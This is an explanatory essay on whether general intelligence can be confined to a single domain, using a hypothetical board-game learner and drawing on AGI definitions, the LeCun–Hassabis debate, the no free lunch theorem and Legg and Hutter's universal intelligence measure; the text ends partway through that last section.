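# Can General Intelligence Be Limited to One Domain?

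## What is being asked when general intelligence is limited to one domain?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence means the capacity to deal with many different kinds of problems, including ones that a system's builders did not foresee. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, which engineers build for one task or a small, fixed set of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with broad cognitive ability. Definitions of AGI differ, but most use humans as the standard of comparison. A system that could master any task in one field, including new tasks, but had little ability outside that field would fall between narrow AI and AGI and fit neither term well. One name for this is domain-restricted general intelligence, though people dispute whether the name makes sense.

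Suppose a program can take the complete rules of any board game, play against itself for a day, and then beat any human opponent. It can do this for chess, Go, or a newly invented game. It can do nothing else, so it cannot translate a sentence, add up a restaurant bill, or explain its moves in words. One could call this program generally intelligent about board games, call it narrow AI that can play many games, or say that neither description fits.

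Counting tasks does not settle whether a board-game program is general or narrow. The program could learn an unlimited number of games, since anyone can make a new one by enlarging the board or changing a rule, but they would all be board games. Yampolskiy (2020) makes this point with set theory in *Human ≠ AGI*. An agent may be general in a "Dedekind-infinite" number of domains, and those domains may still be only part of what a more capable agent could learn. (A set is Dedekind-infinite if all its members can be paired off with the members of only part of it. The even numbers are such a set, and they leave out every odd number.) Google DeepMind researchers who sorted AI systems into narrow and general ones in 2023 did not specify how many tasks separate the two, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* No such number would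 help with the board-game program, because it could pass any threshold by learning more board games.

### Tasks, domains and skills

A task is a problem with a way of scoring answers, such as winning at chess or translating a sentence. A domain is a set of related tasks that people treat as one field, such as board games, medicine, or driving. The scope of a claim about intelligence is the range of tasks that someone makes the claim about or tests it on. Scope can be narrower or wider than a domain. If someone tests a program on forty board games, the scope of the test is those forty games, though the domain contains many more. If a salesman calls the program "intelligent" without qualification, his claim covers far more than board games.

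Skill is how well a system performs one task, however it came to do so. Skill acquisition is learning to perform tasks that the system could not perform before. The AI researcher François Chollet built a theory of intelligence on this difference in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that builders can give a system as much skill as they like by supplying enough prior knowledge or training data, and that its performance then reveals little about how well it would cope with anything new. People overlook this because skill and the ability to acquire it go together in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using an ability that could have been used to learn many other things. Strong play is not evidence of that ability in a chess machine whose programmers supplied the skill.

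Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is a "meta-task" of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. Learning an arbitrary board game from its rules qualifies if "all board games" is a broad range. It seems broad when one considers the endless variety of possible games, but not when one considers everything else a person does in a week.

### Three senses of "general"

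The question is difficult partly because "general" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a system can have one kind of generality without the others.

A system may be general in performance, meaning that it does many different tasks now. Chollet traces this view to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who in 1968 defined the field by the tasks that machines would perform. Some recent measures of AGI are also based on this kind of breadth. Fortune (2026) reported that in 2025 a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety divided general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and scored existing models on them. The strongest model in that comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, reached 57%. The board-game program would presumably score close to zero on such a scale.

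A system is general in its learning if it can learn to do many tasks, regardless of what it can do now. According to a paraphrase that Chollet quotes, John McCarthy, another founder of the field, thought of AI this way and held that machines should do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. Yampolskiy likewise calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn.

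Generality of mechanism means that the same procedure handles many tasks. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether human intelligence works this way. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many researchers attribute this pattern to a single underlying aspect of the mind, the "g factor". Others disagree, including the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan, speaking to Scientific American, and regard the tests as snapshots of a culture's values and conditions.

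The board-game program shows that a system can have generality of learning without generality of performance. On the day of delivery it has never played anything and would lose at noughts and crosses, but it can learn any board game. A cabinet with ten thousand hand-written programs, one for each of ten thousand games, and a switch that selects the right one would have generality of performance without generality of learning. It could play all those games from the first minute, but it could not learn another.

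Exhaustive search can in principle find the best move in any finite two-player game with no dice or hidden cards, by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. This single mechanism covers a vast class of games without any learning. In practice it solves noughts and crosses in a moment, but chess has far too many positions for it ever to finish. A completely general mechanism can therefore produce very little general competence. General competence can also exist without a single general mechanism. The board-game program might contain fifty separate learning methods and a component that picks among them, and a user who saw only its play could not tell. Yampolskiy writes that a single AI agent could combine many algorithms and choose the one that suits the problem.

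These comparisons all take board games as the scope. If the scope is instead everything a person can learn, the program is no longer general in performance or in learning, and its mechanism, even if single, serves only one field. The question of whether the program is "general" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies both a sense and a scope. Domain-restricted general intelligence is general in learning, and its scope is one domain. A system that has it can learn to master any task in that domain, including tasks that did not exist when its engineers finished their work.

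Generality in each sense also comes in degrees. In a conversation on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky says that humans are much more "domain-general" than mice. This can be true even if human generality has limits.

### AGI, narrow AI and the redesign criterion

The term AGI reflects a contrast with systems much narrower than the board-game program. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that this title seemed too controversial, so they asked friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks, but Goertzel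 learned of this only years later.

Goertzel gives two reasons for not using the existing term "strong AI". Its opposite is "weak AI", which is an odd description of a machine like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. "Strong AI" already had a settled meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the claim that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel was not fully happy with "artificial general intelligence" either, because he thinks no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general.

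The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term caught on among researchers who felt, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, that their colleagues had narrowed the field to single tasks such as chess and lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that split researchers into those who pursued the real goal and those who were wasting their time. Some of the supposedly frivolous work on games later helped the field.

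The terms "narrow" and "general" intelligence grew up around two clear cases, the single-task machine and the human-like one. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a narrow system as one whose intelligence is tied to a specific set of tasks, and which people typically must reprogram or reconfigure after even a small change of context. Deep Blue has both features. A program that can handle new board games without being reprogrammed has only the first, since all its tasks are board games.

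Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, calls a system domain-specific if nobody can switch it to a different domain without redesigning it. Deep Blue cannot learn to sort mail from demonstrations, and Watson, the IBM program known for answering quiz questions, cannot drive a car. An average person can work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter without being redesigned, though perhaps only after some teaching.

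By this criterion, the board-game program is domain-specific, because engineers would have to rebuild it before it could sort mail. But it can switch from chess to Go without being rebuilt, so anyone who counts chess and Go as two domains must say that it switches domains unaided. The criterion works only after someone decides where one domain ends and the next begins, and writers differ widely on that. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) puts large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in the same domain-specific class as Go computers and translation software.

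"Redesign" can also mean more than one thing. Suppose the program's learner would work on any problem with moves and outcomes, and only the part that reads in the rules is specific to board games. An engineer could then extend the program to new fields by replacing only the reader. Now suppose the learner itself depends on features of board games, such as players who take turns and rules that never change. Replacing the reader would then achieve nothing. The two versions behave identically until someone modifies them, and as they stand, both have little ability outside board games. But the limit lies in the intelligence itself only in the second version, since the first is limited by what its builders have connected the intelligence to.

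Other writers use retraining as the dividing line. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) requires an AGI to solve distinct problems in different fields without fresh training for each. It classes AlphaZero, a real program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing millions of games against itself, as narrow. The invented program learns each game from nothing, so it would fail this test even within its own domain. People would fail too if the test were taken literally, since a cook needs lessons before driving a taxi. The paper also makes a milder demand, that a system that has learned chess should carry its expertise over to a similar game such as shogi. This is transfer, the effect of learning one task or domain on performance in another. A system could master every board game without any transfer between them if it had time to learn each one from nothing.

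### Three complaints about the phrase

Critics of general intelligence often make several objections at once. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, and that AGI is little more than a good marketing slogan. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, reports a dispute among AI researchers over whether AGI "means anything coherent at all", and adds that companies and governments are making important decisions based on what they think AGI will entail. Critics of domain-restricted general intelligence could likewise object that the idea is incoherent, that no such thing exists, or that the idea has bad effects, and each objection needs its own kind of support.

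One complaint is that the phrase contradicts itself, as "married bachelor" does. A critic can establish this only by showing that the meaning of "general", in the sense that matters for intelligence, includes "not confined to one domain". Some definitions of AGI require every human intellectual ability, but by themselves they show only that the board-game program is not AGI, which a defender of the phrase can accept. A single consistent description of something that fits the phrase would refute the charge, so experiments are irrelevant and it doesn't matter that the program is imaginary.

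The critic would naturally accept the description of the machine but refuse to call it general. The disagreement is then about whether "general" can take a qualifier such as "about board games". Usage supports both sides, sometimes within one paper. Yampolskiy writes that generality "can be domain limited or unlimited" and speaks of agents with "limited domain generality". But he defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can, and if that definition is read without a qualifier, it excludes those agents.

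A different objection accepts that the idea of a general intelligence limited to one domain is consistent, but holds that no such thing could exist, just as physics rules out a perpetual-motion machine even though its description makes sense. Supporting this objection would take a theorem about learning or a body of experiments. One of two opposite ways to argue for it is to deny that any intelligence is general. Gopnik's reasons give some support to this denial: different problems need different abilities, and abilities can conflict, as when young children learn fast and flexibly but plan poorly for the long term. Her argument counts most heavily against an intelligence that could do everything. It would rule out the board-game program only if the games demanded abilities that no single system could combine.

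Alternatively, the critic may argue that no intelligence stays limited to one domain, because fully mastering one field requires knowledge of the rest of the world, or because whatever can learn one field thoroughly can learn others. This could be true of medicine but not of board games, whereas the charge of contradiction, if sound, would apply to every domain. One working system with general intelligence limited to a single domain would refute the claim that no such system can exist.

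The mildest complaint is that the phrase misleads people, even though it is consistent and some systems do or could satisfy it. Evidence for this complaint has to come from readers, buyers and legislators. One could tell a group of buyers that the board-game program is "generally intelligent about board games" and ask what else they expect from it. If many of them expected sound advice on business strategy, that would support the complaint, and the remedy would be a better name. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar remedy for AI research as a whole, making adaptation to useful tasks the goal, with no claim to generality. Renaming the board-game program would not change its abilities, but it could matter in law because, as Mitchell told Scientific American, the definition of AGI that officials adopt could change how they apply policies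 that refer to it.

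## Why is limited generality called a contradiction in terms?

Critics call limited generality a contradiction for two reasons. Some start from a definition of AGI that explicitly rules out restriction to a domain, and under that definition "domain-restricted AGI" is contradictory. Others argue that generality with a limit is not generality, whichever definition of AGI a researcher adopts.

### Definitions that rule out restriction

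In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a 2007 book, Pennachin and Goertzel list what an AGI should be able to do, beginning with the ability to "solve general problems in a non-domain-restricted way", "in the same ...". They write that general intelligence has to work across many fields, "not just in a single area like, say, chess or game-playing". IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), updated in July 2026, still quotes the 2007 wording.

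Later definitions similarly rule out restriction to a narrow domain. In their *Introduction* to a collection on the foundations of AGI, Wang and Goertzel describe intelligence as a general-purpose capability "not restricted to any narrow collection of problems or domains". On its topic page *Artificial general intelligence*, IEEE gives generality as the distinguishing property of AGI.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies "across any domain of tasks, given sufficient time and information". The phrase "across any domain" is ambiguous on its own, because a lenient reader could count the board-game program as generally intelligent for acquiring competencies across one domain. But Bakshi adds that the definition excludes "narrow specialists and domain-specific optimisers", so "any" has to mean "every".

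Adding "domain-restricted" to one of these definitions describes a system that both is and is not restricted. The contradiction is real, but it comes from a choice about how to define a term. If a tennis club defines a member as someone who has paid this year's fee, "unpaid member" is a contradiction, but people who owe the fee still come to play, and the treasurer needs a word for them.

The 2007 wording allows some limits. Its last clause uses humans as the standard for what counts as unrestricted, and Pennachin and Goertzel write in the same chapter that human intelligence is "not all that general". They say much of it serves situations that recurred during human evolution, such as social interaction, vision and movement. Most people estimate probabilities badly when a problem is abstract, but much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation. People can still tackle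 unfamiliar problems by slow methods such as mathematics and computer programming, so Pennachin and Goertzel describe human intelligence as general "in principle".

A charitable reading of this definition is that "non-domain-restricted" means "not confined to a single area", which excludes the board-game program but allows many other limits. If generality ruled out every limit, the definition would contradict itself, because it requires an unrestricted ability but its example is a restricted creature.

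### The dilemma about limited and unlimited generality

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* is a February 2026 position paper by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known critic of the term AGI. The paper poses a dilemma for anyone who wants to define AGI.

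Goldfeder and colleagues argue that no machine could satisfy a definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable. A machine has finite energy, and if it spreads that energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. They also cite the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method works best on every problem. A definition that covers only some tasks, such as those that humans can do or employers pay for, may be achievable, but they say it "can not truly be said to be general". This second objection applies to domain-restricted general intelligence, since its scope is one field.

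They hold that a useful definition must meet three criteria. It must be feasible, meaning the goal is at least theoretically possible. It must be internally consistent, by which they mean that a definition claiming to be general must be general in some meaningful way. It must also be assessable, with a clear measure of progress. They apply these criteria to well-known definitions, including those of Dan Hendrycks's team, OpenAI, Chollet, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. They also examine the definition by Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's account of universal intelligence, which concerns the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments.

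| Definition | What a system must do | Fault alleged by Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks's team | Match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Not consistent: human cognition is not general |
| Hassabis | Do nearly any cognitive task that humans can do | Not consistent: the focus is on humans and leaves out physical tasks |
| OpenAI | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not consistent: this is a subset of tasks. Also not assessable: the set of tasks keeps growing |
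| Chollet | Acquire skills efficiently over a scope of tasks | Not consistent: he calls human cognition general only in a limited sense |
| Morris and colleagues | Perform a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Not feasible with finite resources |
| Legg and Hutter | Achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible: the range includes every computable environment |

When Goldfeder and colleagues call OpenAI's definition of AGI "not consistent", they mean that the description does not match the name. The definition asks for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and does not contain the word "general". The objection is like saying that "koala bear" is a poor name for a marsupial. This is an unusual use of "not consistent", because a definition is ordinarily inconsistent if nothing could meet all its conditions at once, and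 it is easy to imagine systems that meet OpenAI's.

Their charge against Chollet comes closer to identifying a real contradiction, because he uses the word "general" himself. He wrote, putting the word in quotation marks, that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense, and they call this "an inherent contradiction of terminology". The charge holds only if "general", properly used, allows no limit, and they give little argument for that.

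Researchers who call limited generality a contradiction in terms give a reason to doubt the claim in their own survey of the field, which sorts definitions of AGI along two axes. One axis separates systems that can learn tasks from systems that can do them straight away. The other is scope, with four settings: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. The last three set limits. A critic can say that researchers who choose them are misusing the word "general", but a word's meaning depends heavily on how its regular users apply it, and the misusers would include many of the people who work on AGI.

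Even the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues discuss as unlimited in scope exclude some problems. They describe that scope as anything computable, and some well-defined mathematical problems are not computable. They could reply that no machine can solve those problems, so failing at them makes a machine no less general, whereas the board-game program fails at things that other systems do every day. That is a sensible place to draw the line, but drawing it requires a judgment about which omissions matter, and the meaning of "general" alone does not settle that.

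### Are humans an example of limited generality?

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the obvious example of something both general and limited, which is humans. They distinguish two reasons people give for calling humans general. One is that an educated adult can do many kinds of things, from planning to spatial reasoning. The other is that human intelligence can specialize in any task, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They argue that both reasons are circular, because people who give them define generality in human terms and then use humans as the model of it.

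They propose instead that evolution specialized people for survival in the physical world. People find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet ordinary computers can run programs that play far better. Some animals navigate by echolocation, which humans cannot do well.

These examples support different conclusions. Echolocation bears on the breadth of human ability, because it is largely outside human reach, while Carlsen's chess bears on how well humans do a task they can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues write that he is good at chess only "with respect to human performance levels". That is true, but it does not make "good chess player" a contradiction. "Good" needs a standard of comparison, and listeners usually know which one the speaker means, and "general" may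 need something similar.

In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported. LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He said the concept makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialized. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but said the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that the human brain approximates such a system.

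LeCun and Hassabis also disagreed about chess. LeCun said humans are bad at it because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, along with science and the 747. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

In reply to Hassabis and Musk, Goldfeder and colleagues accept the distinction between the two terms but say that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain could in theory compute anything, a real person has finite memory, time and attention, and can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

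Both sides therefore agree that actual people are limited. They disagree about whether an ability that would require unlimited time and memory counts as generality. Hassabis calls the brain general because its design could in theory learn anything, so he is not defending limited generality as such. By his standard, the board-game program might already be general if only its rule reader is specific to board games, but extra memory will never make it general if its learner depends on features of board games.

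Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, defend limited generality more directly. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, they argued that large language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's report for the University of California, they hold that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, human-like workings or superhuman ability. They see no reason to deny that humans have general intelligence just because humans cannot control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. They do require breadth (abilities across several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains).

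They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but answer that people can recognize clear cases without one. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes them: "humans are paradigm examples of general intelligence; a pocket calculator lacks it". If humans are clear cases but cannot do everything, then "general" cannot mean "able to do everything".

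Goldfeder and colleagues would call this circular. Their objection works against someone who claims to have discovered that humans are general, but it is weaker against someone who says that people learned the phrase by applying it to humans and that this use partly gives it its meaning. The argument from clear cases is still open to doubt, because speakers can be wrong about cases they consider clear, as they were when they counted whales as fish. Chen and his co-authors do not rule this out. They call the view that not even humans have general intelligence "coherent and philosophically interesting" in a passage Kenny Easwaran quotes in a comment on the Daily Nous article. They set the view aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI.

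Other critics accept that general intelligence may have limits but dispute where Chen and his co-authors place them. Daniel Story, another commenter on the Daily Nous article, notes that Chen and his co-authors begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, yet dismiss the demand for a body as human-centered bias. He argues that if human tasks set the scope, it should include tasks that involve motor control. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that arguments like theirs rely on benchmark scores and that benchmark-based definitions miss "the generality that was central to the original definitions". But appealing to early definitions does not settle how much generality they required, because the 2007 chapter used humans as its measure and described them as not very general.

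The *Nature* comment distinguishes "general" from "unlimited", but it still requires breadth across several domains. By that standard, the board-game program would not count as general, because it is confined to one domain, and it is closer to the pocket calculator than to a person.

### "General", "everything" and "flat"

Philosophers of language have studied words that apply more or less broadly depending on the conversation. None of the work discussed below concerns AGI, so applying it to "general intelligence" goes beyond what that work claims.

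When a woman standing by her suitcases says, "Everything is packed," she means everything she is taking with her, not everything that exists. In *On Quantifier Domain Restriction* (2000), Jason Stanley and Zoltán Gendler Szabó argued that the structure of such a sentence contains a hidden place for a range of things, which the context fills in. On this account, "everything" always means "every thing in the range", and only the range changes. A speaker can also state the range without contradiction, as in "everything in the kitchen is packed".

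"General" may work in the same way. Calling an intelligence general would then mean that it can deal with all or nearly all of the tasks in some range, and "about board games" would state the range. People already use the term "general practitioner" this way. A general practitioner deals with whatever medical problems patients bring, while a cardiologist deals with hearts. People expect the general practitioner to be a generalist only within medicine, and they don't find the term contradictory.

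The comparison is imperfect because "practitioner" already suggests medicine, which helps to set the range, whereas "intelligence" does not suggest any particular field. A listener who hears that a program is "generally intelligent" will probably assume a wide range, perhaps everything that people ordinarily do. The description would therefore mislead people about the board-game program unless it included a qualifier such as "about board games", which lets the listener correct the assumption. No qualifier can make "married bachelor" consistent, because a married man is not a bachelor with respect to anything.

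Comparing "general" to "flat" is more favorable to LeCun. In the 1970s, Peter Unger argued that a surface is flat only if nothing could be flatter. Roads and tables have tiny bumps, so perhaps no physical object is flat. The argument that humans are not general uses the same reasoning: a person is not really general because something could be more general.

David Lewis answered Unger in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) by arguing that standards of precision shift during a conversation. A cyclist who calls a road flat is right by the standards in force at the time. If Unger then points out the bumps, he raises the standards, and the road is not flat by the new ones, but the cyclist's remark was still true when she made it. Lewis also noticed that people raise standards more easily than they lower them, which gives the stricter speaker an advantage in the argument.

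On this view, people count as general when we are comparing them with Deep Blue, but not when we are discussing every computable task. With the phrase "in a limited sense," Chollet signals that he is using the looser standard while aware of the stricter one, so he does not contradict himself.

Whether the board-game program can count as general depends on whether "general" works like "everything" or like "flat". "Everything" can cover a range of any size, even the contents of a matchbox. "Flat" allows for some bumps, but the Matterhorn would hardly ever count as flat. If "general" worked only like "flat", humans could be general by ordinary standards, but the board-game program would not come close, because it can do almost nothing that people do. The phrase "domain-restricted general intelligence" makes sense only if "general" can also work like "everything". The phrase "general practitioner"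 is fairly good evidence that it can, though one familiar expression cannot prove how the word works in a technical field.

If "general" can mean general over a stated range, almost any system can be called general without contradiction, provided the range is small enough. A calculator is general over arithmetic, and Deep Blue was general over chess positions. Avoiding the contradiction is therefore little to a system's credit. Calling a system general over a range is informative when other systems cover only part of that range. Cardiologists specialize in one part of medicine, and engineers built machines that could play chess but no other board game. An arithmetic calculator passes this test too, since some old machines could only add. But the calculator can't learn, which is a reason not to call it intelligent, regardless of how "general" is defined.

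### Would another name remove the limit?

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that their complaint is only about words. They reply that when a word names the end goal of a field, "semantics are extremely important". They argue that a mistaken idea of generality hides how engineers could build the intelligence the field aims for. They add that the belief in human generality has led some researchers to define AGI as the imitation of humans, a goal they consider far too limited.

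Both of these reasons concern the word's effects on research. They could be correct even if limited generality is consistent, so they support the milder complaint that the term misleads people. Some of LeCun's other remarks fit that complaint better than the charge of contradiction. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* describes a talk in which he called "artificial general intelligence" misleading and proposed "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead. In *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant observed that LeCun denies there is such a thing as AGI but expects machines to surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent. Most people would call such machines AGI.

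The 2026 paper's replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to tasks outside the human domain "that have utility". The paper measures SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues say they included utility to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks. They do not define utility, but they mention economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions.

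SAI's scope is therefore limited to the tasks that humans can do and any others that are useful. It avoids the charge of inconsistency because its name doesn't include the word "general". But a system that adapts only to those tasks also has limited adaptability, and nobody says that calling it "adaptable" is a contradiction. Goldfeder and colleagues would presumably not object to the description "adaptable within board games". They could say that "general" suggests completeness more strongly than "adaptable" does. That is probably true and a fair reason to prefer the new name, but it concerns what the old name suggests to readers.

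They acknowledge that their definition is closest to Chollet's, but unlike him, they reject the word "general" and refuse to measure progress specifically against human intelligence. Rejecting the word does not change the system being described, but the choice of measure has practical consequences, since a benchmark based on human performance could fail to measure abilities that no human has.

The undefined word "utility" also makes SAI harder to assess. To measure how fast a system learns, testers must choose tasks, and two laboratories with different ideas of usefulness could choose different tasks and rank the same systems differently. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize OpenAI's definition because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks, but the set of useful tasks also grows. Testers could time a system's learning on a sample of tasks, but they would still need to decide which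 tasks the sample should represent.

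## Could any intelligence be general without limit?

Anyone who calls limited generality a contradiction assumes that a general intelligence would have no limits. If no intelligence can be without limits, then either nothing can be general or a system can have limits and still be general. The first option makes the word "general" useless for comparing people with mice or with Deep Blue. Under the second, the board-game program could be general, though whether it is would still need to be shown.

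### The no free lunch theorem

The best-known argument against unlimited generality rests on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem concerns search, the problem of finding the best output of an unknown function by trying inputs one at a time. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of drug design, where each input is a mix of chemicals, the output is the chance of recovery, and every trial is expensive. Wolpert and Macready considered all possible functions from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs, weighted equally. They proved that all search methods that never try the same input twice perform equally well on average over these functions. A method that moves toward higher values therefore takes as long, on average, to find the highest one as a method that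 moves toward lower values.

Suppose three boxes, A, B and C, each hold either a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible arrangements. Someone wants to find a 1 by opening as few boxes as possible.

| Contents of A, B, C | Tries needed in the order A, B, C | Tries needed in the order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no 1 to find | no 1 to find |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
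| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Searching in either order finds a 1 on the first try in 4 of the 8 cases and within two tries in 6. The other four orders give the same totals. Choosing the second box based on what was in the first doesn't help either, because the contents of one box are unrelated to the contents of the others. If A holds a 0, four arrangements remain, and B and C each hold a 1 in two of them.

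Now suppose that C always holds a 1, which leaves four arrangements. Starting with C succeeds on the first try in all four, while starting with A succeeds in only two. Starting with C does better only because it suits this set of problems.

Having fewer possible problems does not create such an advantage by itself. Suppose instead that exactly one box holds a 1, and each of the three boxes is equally likely to be that one. Only three arrangements remain, but every search order still finds the 1 on the first try in one case out of three. Everitt and colleagues cite a proof by Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint that all search methods tie if and only if any two functions with the same outputs in a different arrangement are equally probable. A specialist therefore benefits from patterns in its problems, however many problems there are. Confining a system to board games would help it only if board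 games share features it can exploit.

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the theorem against unlimited definitions of AGI, but it does not favor specialists over generalists. Averaged equally over all possible functions, every search method, specialized or general, performs the same as random guessing. This limit matters only if the problems that intelligent systems face resemble a random draw from those functions.

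### Problems in a universe with patterns

According to Chollet, our universe's particular laws of physics make it a specialized environment, and the tasks that arise in it do not follow the theorem's uniform distribution. A cook who finds one spoonful of soup too salty expects the next to be salty as well. If every possible assignment of tastes to spoonfuls were equally likely, the first spoonful would be no guide to the second.

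Chollet distinguishes two kinds of unlimited ability. One, which he calls universality, is the ability to do any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe. The other is ability at any task at all, in the theorem's sense, and the theorem excludes only this kind. He also concludes from the theorem that a learner must make assumptions about its data to learn from them. Humans seem to be born with several, such as that objects do not suddenly vanish and that some things are agents with goals. Chollet thinks these assumptions are what allow people to generalize. A mind without any assumptions could not learn from experience, so it would not be more general than a human mind.

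Everitt and colleagues examined what happens if simple functions get more weight than complicated ones. They used the universal distribution, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and others developed. In this distribution, a function's weight halves with each additional bit in the shortest computer program that produces it. Choosing a program by coin flips and running it gives nearly the same distribution, so the universal distribution is a natural choice for someone who believes that some program generated the function but has no idea which one.

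Under this distribution, some search methods do better than others. Suppose a row has a million boxes and only one holds a 1. The program for "the 1 is in the first box" is short no matter how long the row is, but specifying a typical position takes about 20 bits. The first box is therefore more likely than most others to hold the 1, and a searcher gains by opening it early. Everitt and colleagues proved that such an advantage exists whenever the set of inputs is large enough.

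The advantage is small, though. Everitt and colleagues also proved that, whatever the method, the average number of tries needed to find the best output grows in proportion to the number of inputs. This is because some problems, like the row of boxes, are easy to describe but give almost no clues. If the 1 is equally likely to be in any of a million boxes, finding it takes about 500,000 tries on average. They warn against reading too much into this result, because the proportion of inputs that a method must try could be tiny, perhaps around 2^−100 for a method that takes 100 bits to describe. They add that a preference for simplicity works much better for predicting the next item in a sequence, where methods based on it are, in a certain sense, theoretically optimal.

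The universal distribution does not favor any particular field, such as chess or medicine. A learner that prefers simple explanations has a bias, but that bias does not confine it to one domain. So although the no free lunch theorem shows that every successful learner must have some bias, it does not show that every intelligence must be specialized in the way the board-game program is.

### A score over all computable environments

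Legg and Hutter (2007) used a similar weighting in *Universal Intelligence* to define intelligence without reference to humans or to any chosen field. In their definition, an agent takes actions and an environment responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning the coins if it is right. One head is the best guess if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

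An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its results in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses an action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is one environment. It includes a goal, because it determines which actions bring rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
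- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

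Legg and Hutter could not give all environments equal weight, because there are infinitely many and the total would be infinite. They favored simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58.

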